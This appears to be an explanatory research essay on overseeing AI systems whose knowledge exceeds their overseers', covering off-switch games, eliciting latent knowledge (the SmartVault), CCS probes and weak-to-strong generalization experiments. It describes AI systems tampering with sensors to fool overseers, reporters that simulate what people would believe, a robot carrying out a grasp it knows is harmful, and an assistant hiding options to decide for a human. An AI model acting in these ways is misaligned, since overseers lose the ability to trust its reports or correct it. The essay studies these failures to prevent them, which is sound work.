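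Interference can help when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human is choosing a version of CUDA from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The shortened list is a garbling of the full one for someone who knows nothing about the assistant's policy, but a human who knows the policy learns from it which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one compares whole policies instead of single actions, some optimal pair of policies never interferes. The assistant also doesn't need to hide anything if it has a free and unlimited channel to the human, though Emmons and colleagues doubt that the two will always understand each other. In either case, a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs,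 which interference makes more uncertain but not systematically wrong.

An assistant may also misrepresent a choice to find out what the human prefers, for instance by making two similar computers look different, or simplify a choice because she makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a summary reveals only which option is better. If she chooses by the noisy rule in the RLHF model, with $\beta=1$, she earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a decision maker who uses every signal optimally.

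Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which each of five products has one attribute the human can see and another that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products from the human, which conveys some of what it knows but removes the information she had about those products. An assistant with no private observations did worse the more products it hid, but hiding became more useful as the assistant had more private observations. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

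In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the assistant instead chooses whether to act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. If the human is strictly less informed than the assistant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never waits for her, because her decision could at best match the assistant's. But this result assumes that the two share a payoff, and people usually keep an off switch because they aren't sure that an AI system shares their goals. Economists' persuasion models drop that assumption and give the sender its own aims.

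If each side knows something the other doesn't, the best arrangement is mixed. For example, a human might know whether she runs the old or the new operating system, while her assistant knows which of the two a file-deletion script suits.

| Her system | Payoff from running the old-style script | Payoff from running the new-style script |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-style scripts immediately and waits only with new-style ones, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make an optimal assistant wait for her less often.

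### When the human has private information about values

In the oversight game that Tong analyzes, the assistant has a further reason to ask, because it does not know what the human wants. Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The operator gains 430 from the grasp if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if a bracket is failing. The robot can tell which from its sensors, but the operator knows only that brackets fail 30% of the time. Her expected gain is $0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49$, so she would allow the grasp. She would intervene only if she thought the risk of a failing bracket was above about 34%.

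Asking for the operator's attention reduces the payoff by 100. If she treats a request as routine, she will approve the grasp anyway, so the robot gains nothing by asking and executes a grasp it knows to be harmful. If both instead understand a request to mean that the bracket is failing, she will stop the grasp after any request, whatever she believed before. The robot gives a probability of 0.5 that she minds toppled shelves, and asking is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds $100/840$, or about 0.12. Compared with never asking, this convention raises the payoff by $0.3\times(0.5\times840-100)=96$ on average. The operator still can't inspect the bracket, so she relies on one bit from the robot and on the assumption that the two share a payoff.

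Without the convention, she can learn from accidents. With a failing bracket, the stack topples or the item falls 90% of the time, and neither happens with a sound one. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick followed by some instability, is twice as likely with a failing bracket, and it raises her estimate of the risk that the bracket is failing from 30% to 46%. A single grasp is therefore enough to make her intervene from then on, but the average loss from that grasp is 840.

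## Asking a model what it knows when the answers cannot be checked

The warehouse operator could rely on the robot's request because both wanted the same outcome. Developers who aren't sure that a system shares their goals still want honest answers from it, including answers they can't check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about an early form of this problem, which he called *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a version in which an overseer rewards a system's action according to an estimate of how good the action is. The reward works as intended if the system can't predict the estimate's errors. If it can, exploiting them may earn more reward than doing the job well. Being smarter than the system doesn't necessarily protect the overseer, just as a teacher who writes much better than a student may not know that the student copied an essay.

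### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report what it knows when its overseers can't see the relevant facts. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

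Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, and the actions would be too complicated for people to follow, so people would have the same kind of partial view that misled the raters in RLHF. But the predictor can forecast the footage from a camera that has been tampered with only if its computation takes the tampering into account. The fact that the camera has been tampered with is then *latent knowledge*, which the system uses but does not report.

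To access this knowledge, developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple situations where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in situations that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions, and gives the answer a person would reach from them. The two reporters give the same answers in the simple situations, but when asked whether the diamond is in the vault after a theft that no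 person could detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

If overseers end up with the simulator, they learn nothing new by asking it questions, because its answers depend only on footage and actions they can already see. In Blackwell's terms, the answers are a garbling of the overseers' own signal.

### Why the labels do not favor honesty

Let $x$ be everything the predictor has inferred about a situation, and let $o(x)$ be the part the overseer sees. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an ideal overseer who forms a posterior over what may have happened and uses it to answer a question $q$. This answer depends only on what the overseer sees, so we can write it as $H(q,o(x))$. The simulator always gives this answer. The translator gives an answer $T(q,x)$ that can depend on all of $x$.

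Training compares a reporter $r$ with the overseer's labels and adds up a loss $\ell$, which is zero when the two match and positive when they don't:

$$L(r)=\sum_i \ell\big(r(q_i,x_i),\,H(q_i,o(x_i))\big).$$

The simulator's total penalty is zero for any set of questions, so the translator can tie with it but never beat it. Both reporters match the label when the overseer is right, but when the overseer is confidently wrong, the label is wrong too, and the translator is penalized for a correct answer. Situations that nobody labeled don't count toward the total.

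Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 videos and misjudges 20 of them. The translator, which reports what the model knows, disagrees with those 20 labels, while the simulator, which predicts what the overseer would say, disagrees with none. If the developers find and remove the 20 mistakes, both reporters match every remaining label. Labeling another 100,000 videos in the same way can't make the translator match the labels better than the simulator does.

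The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the limit with two worlds that produce identical footage, although the diamond is still there in only one of them. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers. The overseer also gives both worlds the same label, so if both are in the training data, one of the translator's answers must differ from the label.

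A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to a broad class of training methods. The paper calls an answer *honest* if it is the one the system itself considers most probable, and a system *robustly capable* if it acts optimally no matter how the probabilities in its environment change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a system can learn how those mistakes arise, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor some robustly capable systems over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

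The theorem assumes that the training algorithm is indifferent between solutions that fit the data equally well. Real algorithms favor some of these solutions over others, and they might favor the translator. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behavior alone, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Correct feedback can therefore reward honesty wherever the evaluator can give it.

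### Better labels, penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for remedies through a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a world where that strategy would fail. The world has to be coherent but doesn't have to be likely, so losing the game shows only that a strategy doesn't work in the worst case.

One strategy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool others who watch the footage, and then label the footage herself. Suppose she exploits one of 100 software vulnerabilities that people could think of, and an observer who thinks of three others misses it. A reporter that simulates this observer would get her label wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, would do as well on the operator's labels as the translator.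 It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands. In the notation above, the operator has made $o(x)$ larger, but it is still only part of $x$.

Another strategy is to add a penalty for complexity to the training loss, but for a large enough predictor this penalty favors the simulator over the translator. The translator may be simpler at first, because it needs only the rules that connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a complete model of how a person understands the world. But those rules may get longer as the predictor grows, for instance if it describes the room in terms of atoms or fields and the question is how many people are in it. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed.

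A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator may have to run inference through the whole human model to answer even one question as a person would, while the translator can reuse the work the predictor has already done. But the penalty may fail if the training questions need little inference. The simulator then needs little computation, and if the predictor's model has $10^{13}$ parts, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to find an answer. Adding very hard questions doesn't necessarily help, because neither reporter could solve a problem such as decoding an encrypted message. Still, Christiano and colleagues don't rule out a clever training set that gives the translator a large enough advantage.

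Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across situations. If it reports obvious tampering but not hidden tampering in a nearly identical case, it is probably simulating a person. But a reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. The Alignment Research Center mentions the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator distinguishes worlds that look the same to a person. That reward seems easy to earn dishonestly, because a reporter could vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

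### Activations as an additional signal

A neural network's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Two situations with identical footage can produce different activations, so an overseer who reads them has information that the labels lack. In principle this could remove the overseer's disadvantage, because the activations contain whatever the model uses to make its predictions. A LessWrong entry also titled *informed oversight* mentions letting the overseer see the system's thought processes, and notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the system works.

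In Blackwell's terms, an overseer with a list of a model's activations has the signal but not the table needed to interpret it. Labeled examples can fill in part of the table, but only for questions the overseer can answer. For other questions, the overseer has to assume something about how the model represents truth.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, assume that it respects negation. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements or all the "no" statements, so that the final word itself matters less. It then trains a *probe*, a small function that maps activations to a probability that a statement is true. If the probabilities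 for the two statements are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss is

$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when the probe gives one of the statements a probability near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$, and for two probabilities of 0.5 it is 0.25. The calculation uses no labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues report whichever reading is more accurate.

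"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for a bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS's gain over asking directly was about a quarter of the probe's. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence about lying than it looks, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused it.

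A simulated human's beliefs would also pass CCS's test. If the human is 95% sure that the diamond is in the room and 5% sure that it isn't, a probe that reads off this belief has a loss of only 0.0025, even if the diamond is gone. The loss does not distinguish the model's belief from any other confident and coherent belief that the model represents. Burns and colleagues expect few other features to be consistent in this way. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that CCS can instead pick up whether a statement agrees with the opinion of a character in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, and CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent.

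### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test whether a probe can recover an answer that a model doesn't give, researchers need a model whose answers are known to differ from what it knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, the model with "Bob" in the prompt accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

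The hardest test reproduces the overseer's position. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, where a person could check the answers, and applied them to Bob's hardest questions, where the model's output was wrong and nobody could correct it. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

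Probes on the middle layers tended to track the correct answer whoever was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Alice's questions can't be used to distinguish the two, because the model's output is correct when Alice is in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, measuring performance only on the kind of questions the probe was trained on.

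CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This weakens the main appeal of CCS, which is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single question format and none of it with a mixture of formats.

These experiments show that a model can keep a usable representation of the correct answer while giving a different one. They are less informative about the human simulator, because Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the model needs only when Bob is in the prompt. A probe trained on Alice's questions is therefore unlikely to detect them. A model that has learned to please people might instead represent what they will believe in every situation. On easy questions that belief would match the truth,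 so a probe trained on those questions could detect either the belief or the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also tried using activations for a more modest purpose, detecting when an answer shouldn't be trusted. They recorded how probes responded to Alice's easy questions and flagged cases that looked unusual by comparison. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95 on the same 0-to-1 measure. An overseer could use such a warning without knowing the right answer.

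### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label its own training data. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples})-I(D).$$

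The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count. Predictability alone isn't enough, because giving every example the same label also makes the labels predictable. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The algorithm typically starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It usually keeps changes that raise the score, and it becomes more likely to reject changes that lower the score as it runs. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

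ICM uses the model's probabilities instead of its activations, but it obtains something from the model that the overseer's labels don't contain. With Llama 3 models it nearly matched training on correct labels:

| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
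| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also chose a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on correct labels. In a larger test, they used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. Another Claude model did the scoring, and its training may have shaped its standards.

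The method works only if the concept the overseer wants is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with the usual idea of a good poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the supervision in such methods comes from pretraining, which makes some sets of labels more natural to the model than others.

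ICM may still not avoid the human simulator. Language models learn mainly from what people write, so labels that record what people believe could be just as predictable as labels that record what is true. The result on misconceptions is evidence that ICM can find the true labels even when a false belief is popular, but people have already corrected those misconceptions in writing, and no one has done so for the hidden tampering in the SmartVault.

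### Tests where truth is less prominent

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier benchmarks were too easy. They tested probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models, using datasets with features that real oversight tasks are likely to have. In place of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

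In one experiment, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense had much less effect, which suggests that the methods follow whatever is most prominent to the model, and that a person's opinion is very prominent. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These failures are directly relevant to the SmartVault because an opinion attributed to a person is close to what a human simulator would report.

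When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands over malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained instead on labeled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with the larger model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments, which had no correct answer, as to math problems. Combining several probes, or combining labeled easy questions with unlabeled hard ones, helped only in some cases.

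Llama 3.1 is far from the most capable model of 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer systems, but failures will probably still be hard to notice. Canavan and colleagues could measure the errors because they had the correct answers. An overseer who uses the same method to look for crimes that no person would notice may not learn that it doesn't work until after a disaster.

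Several newer methods try to get a model to state its knowledge directly, and each needs its own assumption to rule out the simulator. *MechELK* (2026) adds a "knowledge direction" to a model's activations so that the model gives its latent answer. It chooses how strongly to add the direction using questions where the model's knowledge is already established, and assumes the same strength will work on other questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. The persona has access to the model's internal states, but if its training rewards whatever looks right to people, it could also become a simulator.

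*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains the model under oversight of varying reliability, tells it how reliable the oversight is each time, and later asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This works if the model extrapolates from better and better overseers to one who sees everything. It could instead extrapolate to an extremely careful person who still sees only the footage, much like the reporter that checks all 100 vulnerabilities.

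A probe may be useful to an overseer even if it is sometimes wrong and no more accurate than the other evidence. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can help if its mistakes differ from those of the model's output and of human reviewers, as with the separate test of the patch. A probe that tracks what people believe would repeat the reviewers' mistakes, so its agreement with them would be no reason to trust the answer more.

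## Strong models trained on weak models' labels: the experiments

A model trained on an overseer's labels can learn to repeat the overseer's mistakes, and in the SmartVault argument, training on those labels never penalizes it for doing so. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens. Measuring that with people and a superhuman model would require correct answers that nobody has, so researchers use a small language model as the overseer and choose questions whose answers they know. The small model is the *weak supervisor*, and the more capable model trained on its labels is the *strong student*.

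### OpenAI's three-way comparison

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced an experiment of this kind in December 2023. It was the first paper from a team that the company had formed to work on controlling superhuman AI. The full account is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Each comparison involves three models:

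1. The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels a new set of examples.
2. The strong student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels.
3. The *ceiling* is another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) shows where the student ends up between the other two:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

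If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is $12/20=0.6$. A student that copied its supervisor, errors included, would have a PGR of 0. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 1 if it does better than the ceiling.

The supervisor is less capable than the student, but both models read the same text. Blackwell's terms, which Burns and colleagues don't use, help to show what a label contributes. The supervisor computes each label from text that the student also has, so the labels would be redundant for a perfect reasoner who already understood the task. But the student doesn't know what the task is, for example whether to judge a review's tone or its accuracy. The supervisor learned the task from correct labels, and the student can learn it from the supervisor's labels, though these also contain the supervisor's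 errors. This fits the view of Burns and colleagues that the supervisor only has to elicit what the student already knows, not teach it new abilities.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

With plain training on the weak labels, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | What the models predict | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|
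| 22 language datasets | A yes-or-no answer, for example about ethics, common sense or sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

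Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets, but in chess they recovered less from the same supervisor. The poor result on reward modeling is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on this kind of prediction.

Burns and colleagues then tried to stop students from copying errors by adding a *confidence loss*, which strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, shows that the simplest version amounts to replacing each weak label with a mixture,

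$$(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{weak}}+\alpha\,\hat y_{\text{student}},$$

where $\hat y_{\text{student}}$ is the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.7 of being true, while the student leans toward false. With $\alpha=0.5$ the student trains toward 0.35, so the example now pushes it toward "false". If the student had leaned toward true, the target would have been 0.85.

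For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. OpenAI says that GPT-4, when supervised this way by a GPT-2-level model, typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students, and it did not work on ChatGPT's preference data.

Other remedies were just as task-specific. In *bootstrapping*, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. With two intermediate models, this improved the PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. In early tests it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. First training the models to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, raised the reward-modeling PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when measured against a ceiling model that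 had the same extra training. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models don't naturally represent the question of which reply people prefer, and that the extra training makes it more prominent.

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and some began to overfit to the supervisors' errors before finishing a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have improved them considerably, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that point. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did. Training on weak labels also made correct answers easier to read from a model's activations. A linear probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, while training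 the whole model on correct labels reached 82%.

### Where the analogy with human overseers breaks down

Burns and colleagues discuss two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models that could make their results too optimistic. One is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. Language models learn from human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes. A superhuman model might therefore become a human simulator much more easily than GPT-4 could simulate its supervisor, and the largest students' low agreement with their supervisors may not carry over.

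The other difference is that the answers may already have been in the pretraining data. Simple science questions like those in one of the datasets probably appear on the internet with human-written answers. A superhuman model may know things that nobody has written down, for example because it learned them through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues used images to test what happens without leaked answers in the pretraining data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students used representations from DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap, so a student can outdo its supervisor without having human answers in its pretraining data. DINO models also don't learn to predict AlexNet's mistakes, so the test doesn't address the worry about imitation.

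### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. All three models were nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, so there was no gap to recover. The PGR was positive on the other 21.

The group explains this in Bayesian terms. The labels fit the supervisor's flawed rules better than they fit the truth, but pretraining has given the student a higher prior on the truth than on those rules. With enough training, the labels can outweigh that prior, which would account for the overfitting Burns and colleagues saw.

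EleutherAI's attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. The confidence loss outperformed plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues also saw little effect from it at these model sizes. Having students relabel their own training data and then training fresh copies on the new labels did not consistently improve performance. Dropping the 10% of examples where a probe most strongly contradicted the weak label lowered performance on many datasets.

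EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Because each method's effect varied so much across datasets, the group also concludes that an overseer needs a more reliable signal than the weak labels to check whether a student has generalized correctly.

### Nine agents search for better methods

Plain training fell far short of what is possible on at least one task. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that AI agents had closed almost the whole gap on chat preferences, where a model predicts which of two replies people preferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the details in the full study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Part of the test data came from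 datasets not used in training.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. These were training on all the weak labels, training on only the high-confidence ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace, access to a shared forum and code store, and a server that scored its predictions. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data or using interpretability tools. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents spent many more hours on the problem than the two researchers did, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better with equal time. Agents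 without different starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a lower PGR, just under three times the human baseline.

The study describes five of the agents' methods:

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction | Favors labels that match a direction in the student's activations | 0.93 |
| Error rates | Corrects labels using an estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong | 0.78 |
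| Overlap | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Confident first | Trains on the supervisor's more confident half, then gently on everything | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Softens labels that the student makes little progress in learning | 0.62 |

All of these except "confident first" judge a label by something the student already knows or finds easy to learn. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes the general idea as a score that uses features of the example and the label, but not the true answer, to estimate the probability that a weak label is correct.

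### Using a truth direction as a second opinion

The method that scored 0.93 uses contrast-consistent search (CCS), the probe from the previous section that needs no labels, to check the supervisor.

1. The student reads each pair of replies in both orders. CCS looks for a direction in the activations along which the two orders get opposite and confident answers, and the method keeps the layer where it succeeds best. To decide which end of the direction means "better", the method picks the one that matches the majority of the weak labels.
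2. Each example gets a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and the weight is close to zero.
3. The student makes one pass through a sample of the data in which examples with high weights appear more often. It trains on the supervisor's labels.
4. The method then drops the labels. It makes small random changes to some of the student's weights, tests them on 200 unlabeled training examples, and moves toward changes that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.
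5. Sixteen students trained in this way vote on the test examples, with the most extreme predictions removed.

In step 4, let $p$ be the probability that the student gives to reply A when A comes first, and $p'$ the probability it gives to reply B when B comes first. The consistency score is $1-|p-(1-p')|$. A student with $p=0.9$ and $p'=0.1$ gets a perfect score of 1, while one that favors whichever reply comes first, giving it 0.9 both times, gets 0.2.

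The second step does the most to combine the two sources. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the probe 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 56% of examples and both wrong on 6%, so when they agree, the label is right about 90% of the time ($0.56/0.62$). This is the same effect as in the overseer's separate test of the patch, and it disappears if the probe and the supervisor make the same mistakes.

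The later steps do little to correct a probe that has found the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues showed that CCS tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the model. A student that confidently and consistently preferred longer replies would also score well in step 4, so the method depends on the weak labels having already steered the student toward the right feature.

### Estimating the supervisor's error rates

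The method that scored 0.78 treats each weak label as a noisy measurement of the true preference and estimates how noisy the label is. The untrained student first chooses between the two replies under several differently worded prompts, with the replies shown in both orders. Its average preference gives a prior $\pi$ that reply A is better, and the variation across prompts indicates how reliable that prior is.

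The method then fits a model of the supervisor's errors. The error rates can vary with the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the supervisor and student agree. In Blackwell's terms, this model estimates the supervisor's information structure, with the true preference as the state and the weak label as the signal. The true preferences are unknown, so the method uses the error rates that make the observed labels most probable, given the student's priors.

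Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the label. If the supervisor has chosen reply B on a kind of example where it is right with probability $q$, whichever reply is better, the probability that A is nevertheless better is

$$\frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q)+(1-\pi)q}.$$

With a prior of 0.8 for A, the probability of A after a label against it is 0.63 when $q=0.7$, so the student's opinion outweighs the label. When $q=0.9$, the probability is 0.31, and the label outweighs the student's opinion. When $q=0.5$, the label carries no information and the probability stays at 0.8.

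The student trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels. The method then re-estimates the error rates from the improved student's predictions and repeats the cycle once more. This is a form of *expectation-maximization*, a standard technique for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved data. However, if the student has a strong and mistaken preference, the method can count the supervisor's correct labels as errors, and there may be no sign of this in the unlabeled data.

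### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to judging solutions to math and coding problems, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The runner-up reached 0.75 on math, but on coding its student did worse than the supervisor. This method relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much weaker for code.

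The same dependence may explain a disappointing trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. The trial used what Anthropic calls the agents' most effective method, which the full study identifies as the error-rate method. The method raised the held-out score for chat helpfulness by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues had asked the model only for an immediate choice of A or B, and they think letting it reason first might have worked better.

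*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with little data, noisy rewards or rewards the model generates itself. Success depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand and on whether its written reasoning supported its answers. Models whose rewards stopped rising early had memorized answers, and more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help them. Training on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning helped.

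A high PGR on one dataset is also weak evidence of a high PGR on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others that were also meant to measure helpfulness or harmlessness. On average, students trained in the plain way fell 1.01 points short of the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.37 points short on the others. Most of the larger shortfall came from differences between the datasets and would have remained with correct labels. The weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of it, and penalizing students for moving too far from their pretrained representations cut that part to 0.23 points.

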